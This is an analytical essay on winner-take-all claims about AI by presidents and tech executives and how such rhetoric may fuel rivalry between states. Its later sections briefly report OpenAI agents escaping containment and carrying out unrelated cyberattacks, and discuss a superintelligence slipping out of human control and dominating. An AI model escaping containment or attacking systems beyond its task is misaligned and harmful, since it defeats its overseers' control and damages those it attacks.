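# Winner-take-all claims about AI by political and company leaders, and their effect on rivalry between states

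## What a winner-take-all claim says and whether it could be true

A winner-take-all claim about artificial intelligence is a statement that whoever leads in AI will gain lasting dominance, while everyone else gains little or loses what they have. Presidents, officials and heads of AI companies have made such claims since at least 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world. A government that believes such a claim has reason to treat a rival's progress as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the claim is true.

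Donald Trump's version of the winner-take-all claim is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes it as an example of a race narrative that has taken hold in the United States. Such a narrative describes AI development as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, with a finish line and one winner.

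### Three claims in one slogan

A slogan like Trump's merges three claims: AI matters greatly, being ahead in it brings an advantage, and the leader takes everything. People often cite evidence for one of the weaker claims as if it supported the strongest.

The view that AI matters greatly is easy to defend. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological development would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But a change of that size could enrich latecomers too. Electricity changed nearly everything without any one country taking all the gains.

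The claim about advantage is also fairly safe. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine stall Russian advances. He thinks the first armies to exploit advanced AI may similarly be able to take or hold marginal territory, and he does not see this as particularly new in the history of military technology.

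For the leader to take everything, the advantage has to outweigh whatever a rival still has, and it has to last even though the rival sees it coming. That is a much taller order, and most of the people who defend the claim do so by pointing to AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

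### What a state would win and what its leaders think it would win

The prize is what a state would gain by leading in AI, while the perceived stakes are what its leaders believe they would gain by winning and lose if the rival won. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on these beliefs. Even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared a rival was about to do it could still take preventive action, meaning an attack, sabotage or coercion to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage.

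Governments can reach that point without anyone wanting a fight. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, which then seems to confirm the first state's fear. Second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the other side believes, make this worse. A government that thinks AI dominance is a fantasy may still have to prepare for trouble if it believes its rival takes the idea seriously.

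### How a small lead could become dominance

There is a serious argument behind the winner-take-all slogans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine" and pieces it together from its proponents' writings. One proponent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made the case at length in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*.

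In the first step of the argument, AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Each generation of models then helps to build a better one, a loop usually called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the use of coding agents in AI engineering.

Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea takes time to get through procurement and production and into daily practice, and that AI research itself needs chips and electricity, which come from factories and power stations. Proponents answer that AI will speed up the design and manufacture of chips as well. Nobody can settle this yet, but the objection is probably weaker for research than for wealth or weapons, because a laboratory can use its own new model the day it is ready, while a shipyard cannot put one to use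 that quickly.

For a winner-take-all claim to be true, the lead also has to widen. If better AI speeds up research, whoever automates research first should get further ahead of everyone else. Aschenbrenner writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Whether that follows depends on the kind of growth. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every *T* months for both sides, and that the follower is *L* months behind on the same path. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

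*R* = 2^(*L*/*T*).

With a doubling time of a year and a lag of three months, *R* is about 1.19, so the leader is 19 percent ahead. The lead will still be 19 percent in ten years, because steady exponential growth doesn't change the ratio. Proponents often describe the coming progress as exponential, but their argument requires the doubling time itself to shrink. If *T* falls to one month, the same three-month lag gives an *R* of 8.

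Even then, the follower reaches the leader's present level three months later, so dominance has to come from something the leader does in that window.

The standard objection is that rivals can steal or imitate the leader's work. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them does not have to repeat the research. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Rivals can also imitate the leader legally, because published methods and freely downloadable models give them access to a good deal of its work.

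The last step turns a lead in AI into power over other states. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. As Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the idea, the holder could neutralise every opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk. Proponents have in mind means such as missile defences that undo mutually assured destruction, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that multiplies a country's output.

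The holder could then use the window to shut down all other AI programmes, by threat or by war, and make the lead permanent. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Not every proponent expects an attack. In Aschenbrenner's version, once the United States is clearly winning, it offers China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime.

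### Fearon's objection

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues disputes the military half of that last step. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon holds that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, with a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a state would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless it had another great power as an ally. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States is far richer and has thousands more warheads, but this has not changed North Korea's security, and an AI-driven economic boom would not change it either.

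To remove this protection, AI would have to give its owner either a first strike that destroys an enemy's entire arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons almost simultaneously. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The target can also add decoys, further isolate its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves at random.

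Defence looks harder still. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, and can surround them with decoys. An attacker could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Smugglers already move large volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and a small nuclear device could travel the same way. Work on evading missile defences has already begun without help from AGI. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

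Proponents have answered doubts about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about the question may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon had objected that nobody can usefully define something that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is logically fair, but Fearon also points out that if we may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, a race to build it makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

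Given what is known now, Fearon's case is the stronger one for the conquest of a state with well-hidden nuclear forces. Slow production strengthens it, because the arsenals already exist and the machines needed to defeat them have yet to be built. But the winner-take-all claim is broader than that, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon also concedes that if one side could root out enemy cyber intrusions while disabling the enemy's command systems, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a time, and that states might restore their deterrents through an arms race with its own dangers.

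The dominance argument also depends on the assumption that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes this less likely, because competitors skimp on safety, and that a superintelligence outside human control might itself become dominant. In that case, no state would have won, even though somebody had built a superintelligence first.

### How far behind the followers are

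The claim that small leads widen can be partly checked. Companies release some models as "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run them. The best of these are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States. It is rough because Chinese companies can keep models closed too.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score on a broad index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also calculated how far behind several open-weight models were on the day of their release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi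 K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These lags vary but show no upward trend.

Other yardsticks give longer lags:

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Cyber skills, UK government tests | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 index | 6–7 months |

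The research group Epoch AI produces the general index. The split between public and private benchmarks comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to real ability. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the cyber tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and measured a wider gap, of 6 to 10 months, through most of 2025. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

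A model that is a few months behind can perform much worse. British and American government testers assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

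The steadiness of the lag matters more to the dominance argument than its exact length. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months, longer than most of the measurements above, but still describes it as remarkably stable, even though the open laboratories have far smaller budgets. Imitation has therefore kept up so far, and public models do not show any company pulling away for good.

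A company's private models might be further ahead than its public ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have strong reason to keep its best system to itself. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much AI a country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. With equally good models and seven times the computing power, the United States could run many more copies. And if progress became ten times faster, 93 days of progress would equal about two and a half years at the present rate.

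Contrary to the winner-take-all claim, second place is worth a good deal, at least for now, because a follower's model can be dangerous in its own right. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3, the model that Barry placed six to seven months behind on cyber, attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six versions for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

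### A prophecy that makes itself true

A claim can be false when someone first makes it and become true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true" (quoted in Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). His example was a bank run, in which depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail and take their money out, which causes the bank to fail.

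Biggs turns the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy into a sequence: X believes that Y is *p*; X therefore does *b*; because X does *b*, Y becomes *p*. Two further conditions apply. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of those involved must misread what happened, taking the outcome as proof that they were right all along. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, but they know this, so keeping left is a convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

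In one of Biggs's examples, X attacks Y because it believes Y is aggressive, and Y fights back. An AI race could be self-fulfilling in much the same way. One government believes that its rival is racing towards superintelligence and speeds up its own programme, and the rival, which had other plans, begins to race in reply. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American belief that China is already racing could bring such a race about.

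With a self-fulfilling prize, the winner does dominate, but only because everyone prepared for that outcome. Governments that expect a single winner might cut rivals off from chips and research, which would stop followers from catching up. They might rebuild their armed forces around AI until a lead in AI translated directly into a military advantage. Weaker states might give in early to whichever side looked likely to win. If they had all expected something else, the same technology would have spread and the lead would have disappeared.

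Winner-take-all claims can create a race more easily than they can create a prize. A race exists if enough governments compete, but the prize depends partly on what machines can do. Believing in the prize will not help a computer find a submarine that its sensors cannot detect. States could therefore race for a prize that does not exist. The belief could even make itself false, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. For example, a nuclear power that fears a disarming strike may disperse and hide its missiles until no such strike can work, which is roughly what Fearon expects.

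Biggs finds another problem in Merton's main example. Merton held that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be intellectually inferior, and that the poor schooling then produced the poor results. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would have changed nothing. An official who wants money for chips, or a company that wants lighter regulation, may likewise talk of winner-take-all stakes without believing in them. The evidence therefore has to show, in this order, whether the speakers believe the claim, whether their belief changes what governments do, and whether what governments do makes the claim true.

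## What presidents and officials have said since 2017

Vladimir Putin made the most quoted winner-take-all claim at a careers event for schoolchildren, an "open lesson" he gave in Yaroslavl, Russia, on September 1, 2017. The lesson lasted 45 minutes and reached 16,000 schools and more than a million people, according to *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), a report by the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT.

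### The lesson in Yaroslavl

The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives Putin's opening remarks in English, which don't mention AI. Putin urged the pupils to choose a profession early. He told them that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had much more effective technology and administration, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. The promising fields he listed included space exploration, new energy sources, transport, biology and cognitive science. The line about AI must have come later, apparently while he was talking to pupils over a satellite link.

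Putin's remark is best known in RT's translation: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Just before it, he had called AI the future of all humankind and spoken of "colossal opportunities" and threats that are hard to predict. The Russian for "ruler of the world" is *vlastelin mira*, a phrase still familiar enough in 2026 for RBC to use it in the headline *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). It sounds grander than the English, since *vlastelin* is also the word used for "lord" in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*.

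Putin then said that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the translation used by the Associated Press in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). GantNews reports him as saying that no particular "pair of hands" should hold a monopoly. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share the technology with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology.

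Russia's promise to share AI as it shares nuclear technology was easy to make, because Russia was not leading in AI. The promise was also more limited than it sounds, since Russia sells other countries nuclear power stations but not warheads. A country that led in AI would keep its lead if it shared the technology on those terms.

According to the Associated Press, Putin also told the pupils that drones would fight future wars, and that once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have "no other choice but to surrender". This was the closest he came to explaining how a technical lead would let a country rule others.

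### The sentence without its context

By September 4, Putin's remark was circulating without his warning against monopoly. Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017) left out the warning and added Elon Musk's reply that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". On the same day, Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected "more excitable outlets" that had presented the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world. Meyer thought Putin's worry about monopoly was close to Nick Bostrom's and Musk's.

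Putin's remark has been repeated more widely than the warning and the promise to share that followed it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with the remark, ending it at "ruler of the world". In July 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* still used the sentence as a motto, presenting it as "an outlook on geopolitical dominance". *Putin*, a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN, was more complete than much of the English-language coverage because it included both the warning and the promise.

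Putin's full remark is still a winner-take-all claim, because warning against a monopoly on world rule implies that somebody might get one. But the warning makes him sound more afraid that somebody else will win than intent on winning himself, which fits what he had told the same pupils about countries with better technology. A security dilemma can begin this way, when one government voices a fear of domination and foreigners who hear only half of the remark take it for an ambition to dominate.

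Putin's talk also covered monopoly and surrender in drone wars. This is hard to reconcile with a post on an LSE blog, which went too far in suggesting that he might have meant the benefits of AI to business and society, and the new business and social leaders it would bring forward.

### Putin's later versions

Putin returned to the idea on May 30, 2019, as TASS reported in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. He said that "if someone can have a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence", the consequences are clear to everyone: "they will rule the world". An analysis in Tufts University's *Alumni Media* read this as Putin repeating his belief that a big enough lead in AI brings unprecedented power, including military power.

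The 2019 statement repeated the 2017 claim about ruling the world, with the important change that this now required a monopoly on AI rather than just a lead. Someone always leads, even if only by two months, but a monopoly exists only if everyone else has failed to build or copy the technology. The later claim is therefore much easier to defend, but it is much less relevant to the present, when followers are months behind and still in business.

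Putin's practical conclusion also changed. He now demanded "technological sovereignty" in AI, meaning that Russia must have its own, and tied it to the country's security and defence. A state can pursue sovereignty without coming first, because it only needs AI good enough that nobody else can dictate to it.

Putin's emphasis varied in later years. At the 2020 AI Journey, an annual Russian conference on AI, he described the technology as the basis of humanity's next leap forward. In extracts in consult-cct.ru's *Человек должен контролировать машины*, he compares AI's dangers to those of nuclear energy, which depend on how carefully people use it. At the 2023 conference, he warned that the West specifically must not be allowed a monopoly and promised a much more ambitious Russian strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*.

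Reports of Putin's speech to AI Journey on November 26, 2026 differ on whether he stood by his 2017 claim that the country leading in AI will rule the world. According to RBC, a Moscow business news outlet, he revised it, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, which also requires people and autonomous systems working together. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) reports that he repeated the claim and said he had first made it "10 years ago", though it had been nine years.

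Both accounts could be right if Putin recalled his old line and then qualified it. They also differ less than Infox.ru's headline suggests. In the headline, a single leading country becomes master of the world, but in the report beneath it, leading *countries* become its masters, which is not a winner-take-all claim because several countries could rule at once.

Putin's fear was more specific than in 2017. Infox.ru reports him saying that Russia must avoid a situation in which somebody abroad can press a button and everything stops working. RBC also reported his concern that AI with foreign values could shape people's minds. In RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026), he describes AI as a tool that could become even more powerful for creation or for harm, including in war. A week earlier, according to AiF's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество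 РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he had credited Russia with a global advantage in AI. Russia has little obvious claim to such an advantage, given that the United States and China together account for more than four-fifths of the computing power added since 2022.

### Other leaders, 2018 to 2025

In a 2018 interview with *Wired* about France's AI strategy, French president Emmanuel Macron said that "the winner takes all in this field". He was talking about business, and feared that France would suffer the disruption without getting the jobs. That would be a serious loss, but far less serious than foreign rule.

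American officials were more careful at first. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, and that in fields such as advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan was arguing for an advantage and did not say that the follower would end up with nothing. A rival might still take little comfort from this, because a policy of maximising the lead sets no limit on how far ahead Washington would try to get.

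Under Donald Trump, the language of winning became official. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would "be won by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". He said that the United States was the leader in AI and planned to remain so. He offered other countries a partnership and warned that those who took technology from authoritarian governments were chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". In July 2025, Trump said that America had started the AI race and would win it.

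Not every leader accepted that AI was something for one country to win. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit with Macron and used his speech to call for open-source systems and for access to AI for everyone, especially in poorer countries. India had an obvious interest in this position, since it was unlikely to come first.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump made his best-known winner-take-all claim about AI on September 13, 2026, while watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg. He was answering a reporter who asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed.

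Trump said the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He accepted that guardrails were possible but gave no details, and he blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's report from Ireland, adds that he thought winning itself would help deal with the risks.

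In that setting the slogan was mainly an argument against delay. If second place is worthless, no safety measure that would lose the lead can be justified, and nobody has to discuss what the measure would achieve. The claim that winning reduces the danger is harder to defend, given Rendall and colleagues' point that racing makes control of the technology less likely.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a similar position but made a smaller claim. Johnson said AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but that losing America's edge over China "would be a national security threat". He wanted industry leaders to meet and work something out. Unlike Trump's claim, Johnson's described a threat that a country can measure, reduce and bargain over.

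AI was also an election issue by then. Voters in both parties blamed data centres for lost farmland, strained water supplies and higher electricity bills. Trump kept supporting the centres while other politicians backed away. A race with China is a useful argument for persuading people to accept a data centre nearby, whether or not one believes the winner would dominate the world.

### The change to "super intelligence"

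Later in September Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". He had already said in his July 2025 speech on the AI race that he could not stand the word "artificial" and that the name should change. So the new term probably reflects taste and salesmanship more than any decision to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

The White House website also suggests that the administration has put a new label on an existing policy. When the site published *ICYMI* (2026), a notice about a Fox News interview with Trump, in November 2026, its menu of top priorities listed "Lead the World in SI" first, above the economy and national security. That entry linked to the page on technology and innovation, and another menu item still used "AI".

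China's foreign ministry replied politely on September 26 that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). That doesn't commit China to the name, let alone to the idea that there is a prize to compete for.

When the two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump had made the same objection in Doonbeg, but in Shenzhen he was speaking to the rival he wanted to beat.

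On December 4, Trump called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win, according to Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Life.ru, a Russian site that receives funding from Russia's digital ministry, paraphrases him in Russian, so his exact words may have differed.

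Trump made this claim while praising Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had just faced questions from a Senate committee about whether advanced chips might be reaching China in spite of export controls. Trump said he hoped the inquiry would not get in the way of Huang's work. If chips are the most powerful weapon in the world, and whoever reaches superiority first wins, one would expect the president to want the inquiry pursued vigorously. He may have thought the suspicion unfounded, or Nvidia too valuable to disturb. Still, his claim is hard to read as the considered view of someone who expects his country to lose everything if chips leak.

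### What the winner would get

The statements look alike until one asks what exactly each speaker expected to happen.

| Statement | What the winner gets | Who wins | For how long | What happens to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | Rule over the world | The leader, who ought to share | Not stated | Surrender, if its drones lose |
| Macron, 2018 | The new industries | The leading businesses and their countries | Not stated | Disruption without the jobs |
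| Putin, 2019 | Rule over the world | A monopolist | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vance, 2025 | "The AI future" | The United States, with partners | Not stated | Dependence on an "authoritarian master" |
| Trump, September 2026 | Not stated | The United States or China | Not stated | Not stated |
| Putin, November 2026, in Infox.ru's account | Mastery of the world | The leading countries | Not stated | A foreigner's button can switch it off |
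| Trump, December 2026 | Victory in the technology race | The first to reach superiority | Not stated | Not stated |

Nobody in the table said how long the winner's position would last, though this affects whether a rival would go to war over it. A state that expects to trail for five years can wait, copy and negotiate, whereas one that expects to trail forever may think that now is its last chance to act. Listeners have to guess the duration, and a phrase like "ruler of the world" could lead them to assume a long one.

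The theorists of dominance are far more explicit than the politicians, and expect the winner to hold a permanent lead over a defenceless loser. Amadori and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The theorists also worry about risks that the politicians leave out. Amadori and colleagues, for example, note that a state might win the race and then fail to remain internally stable.

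The slogans are therefore not short versions of that theory. Macron was talking about industry. In 2026 Putin feared dependence and sabotage, which a country can suffer even from a supplier without a monopoly. Trump says "wins" without saying what is won, so listeners can take the prize to be anything from export earnings to world government. This vagueness probably helps the slogan, because people who disagree about the prize can all repeat it.

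### What public words show about belief

A public statement of this kind is usually cheap talk, meaning that it costs the speaker nothing whether or not it is true. It can still be sincere. But how much a listener should learn from it depends on how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing without believing it:

odds of belief after hearing the words = odds before × P(words if the speaker believes them) / P(words if the speaker does not).

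A president's use of the winner-take-all slogan is only weak evidence that the president believes it, because the slogan is so useful to people who don't. In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the president believes it. If a believer has a 90 percent chance of using the slogan, and a non-believer who wants to fend off regulation has a 60 percent chance, then a believer is 1.5 times as likely to use it, and hearing it raises the listener's estimate to only 60 percent. Almost any plausible numbers give a small change.

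A statement against interest hurts the speaker's own case, so non-believers have little reason to make one. If a believer would make one 30 percent of the time and a non-believer only 3 percent, the ratio is 10, and an even chance that the speaker is a believer rises to about 91 percent. Courts in several countries reason similarly when they admit a secondhand report of a statement because the statement was so damaging to the speaker.

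Few of the statements above pass this test. Putin's most credible words in Yaroslavl were probably his admission that other countries had much more effective technology and administration than Russia. A president would not readily admit this to a million schoolchildren, so it is good evidence that he thought Russia was behind. His "ruler of the world" line is weaker evidence of what he believed, because it is the kind of thing people tell pupils to interest them in science. The revision that RBC reported in 2026 is even weaker evidence of a change of mind. Russia lacks the best models, so its president has a strong reason to say that having them is not enough.

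Putin returned to the theme before different audiences over nine years, so it was not a slip of the tongue. The repetition is only slight evidence that he believes it, because politicians also repeat lines that are effective.

Private remarks are better evidence of what leaders believe than public ones, mainly because leaders gain less from using a slogan in a closed meeting. The people in the room may know the subject, and they may have to spend money or move troops based on what they hear. But private remarks can also be insincere, because leaders have to persuade their own cabinets, and agencies that want bigger budgets have to persuade their leaders. Former officials who later describe these meetings also remember selectively, so their accounts are most convincing when they make them look bad.

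Foreign governments also have to work out what such statements mean, and they have less information. A Chinese official who reads "Lead the World in SI" on the White House website cannot tell whether it means selling more American software or building a machine that could disarm China. The first meaning is more likely, but a cautious official will plan for the second because missing it would be far more dangerous.

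## What company leaders have said and who promoted the race narrative

Company leaders and investors have described what winning the AI race would bring in more detail than presidents have, usually while seeking something from the government. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an early claim of this kind in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu quotes him in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article that collects nearly a decade of such claims.

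### From Andreessen to Wang

Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in June 2024, when he based a policy proposal on his argument about the intelligence explosion in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Such stakes would make almost any expense look reasonable, and he called for a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and power supply to beat China.

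In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI contrasted a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, with an authoritarian one, and used Putin's remark about ruling the world to show what was at stake. OpenAI repeated the contrast in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

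In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

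Aschenbrenner had also imagined making China an offer from a position of strength, but his included a promise not to interfere in its affairs, while Amodei's required China to change its political system. For the Communist Party that is close to the worst possible outcome, so a Chinese official who took Amodei's essay for American policy would have good reason to think everything was at stake, whatever he thought of the technology.

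Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and works for the Pentagon, when he took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* on January 21, 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. The advertisement did not limit its claim to war-fighting, as Wang had when he told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into war-fighting "wins". Even Fearon, who doubts that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, thinks early adopters may win some territory.

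### Zuckerberg on the value of a month

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the most specific argument against delay. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), he writes that competitors copy innovations within months, but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced models. He concludes that the United States should speed up its own companies, slow down its rivals and keep its export controls on chips. He warns that any policy that held back American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk.

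Zuckerberg values a two-month lead for commercial reasons. Customers may well move to whichever model is best, and a company two months ahead can earn a great deal from them. He then applies the same figure to countries without explaining what a two-month lead would let a state do that it could not do otherwise.

The copying also weakens his case against short delays. If foreign companies learn from American models after release, delaying a release also delays the copying, and the American company can use the model in its own research in the meantime. A month's delay would therefore not automatically shrink the lead by a month, though the company would lose sales and the country would lose some ground wherever rivals are advancing without copying.

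Other parts of the essay are less absolute. Zuckerberg accepts that if American companies extend their lead by more than a few months, taking longer over new risks may be safer. He also describes a route to dominance that has little to do with countries, in which a self-improving AI might find ways to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt and so outdo everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is to spread superintelligence widely and have people direct most of it. He wants a balance of power among people and companies but a clear lead for one side among states, and he hardly discusses how the other side would react.

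### Three executives ask for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, a month after Zuckerberg's essay, three of his competitors backed the kind of slowdown he had warned against. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and he wanted to give work on preventing the risks time to catch up. He also pointed to OpenAI agents that had escaped containment and carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their tasks. He said a more capable swarm with similar misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage" (quoted in Day, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

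Altman agreed the same day. He said the subject had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to follow Amodei in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Pressure had also been growing inside the industry. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit working in AI and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

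This was a large change for Amodei. In January he had argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In his January essay, he named China as the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The change was nearly as large for Altman, who had asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing in May 2025 (transcript quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

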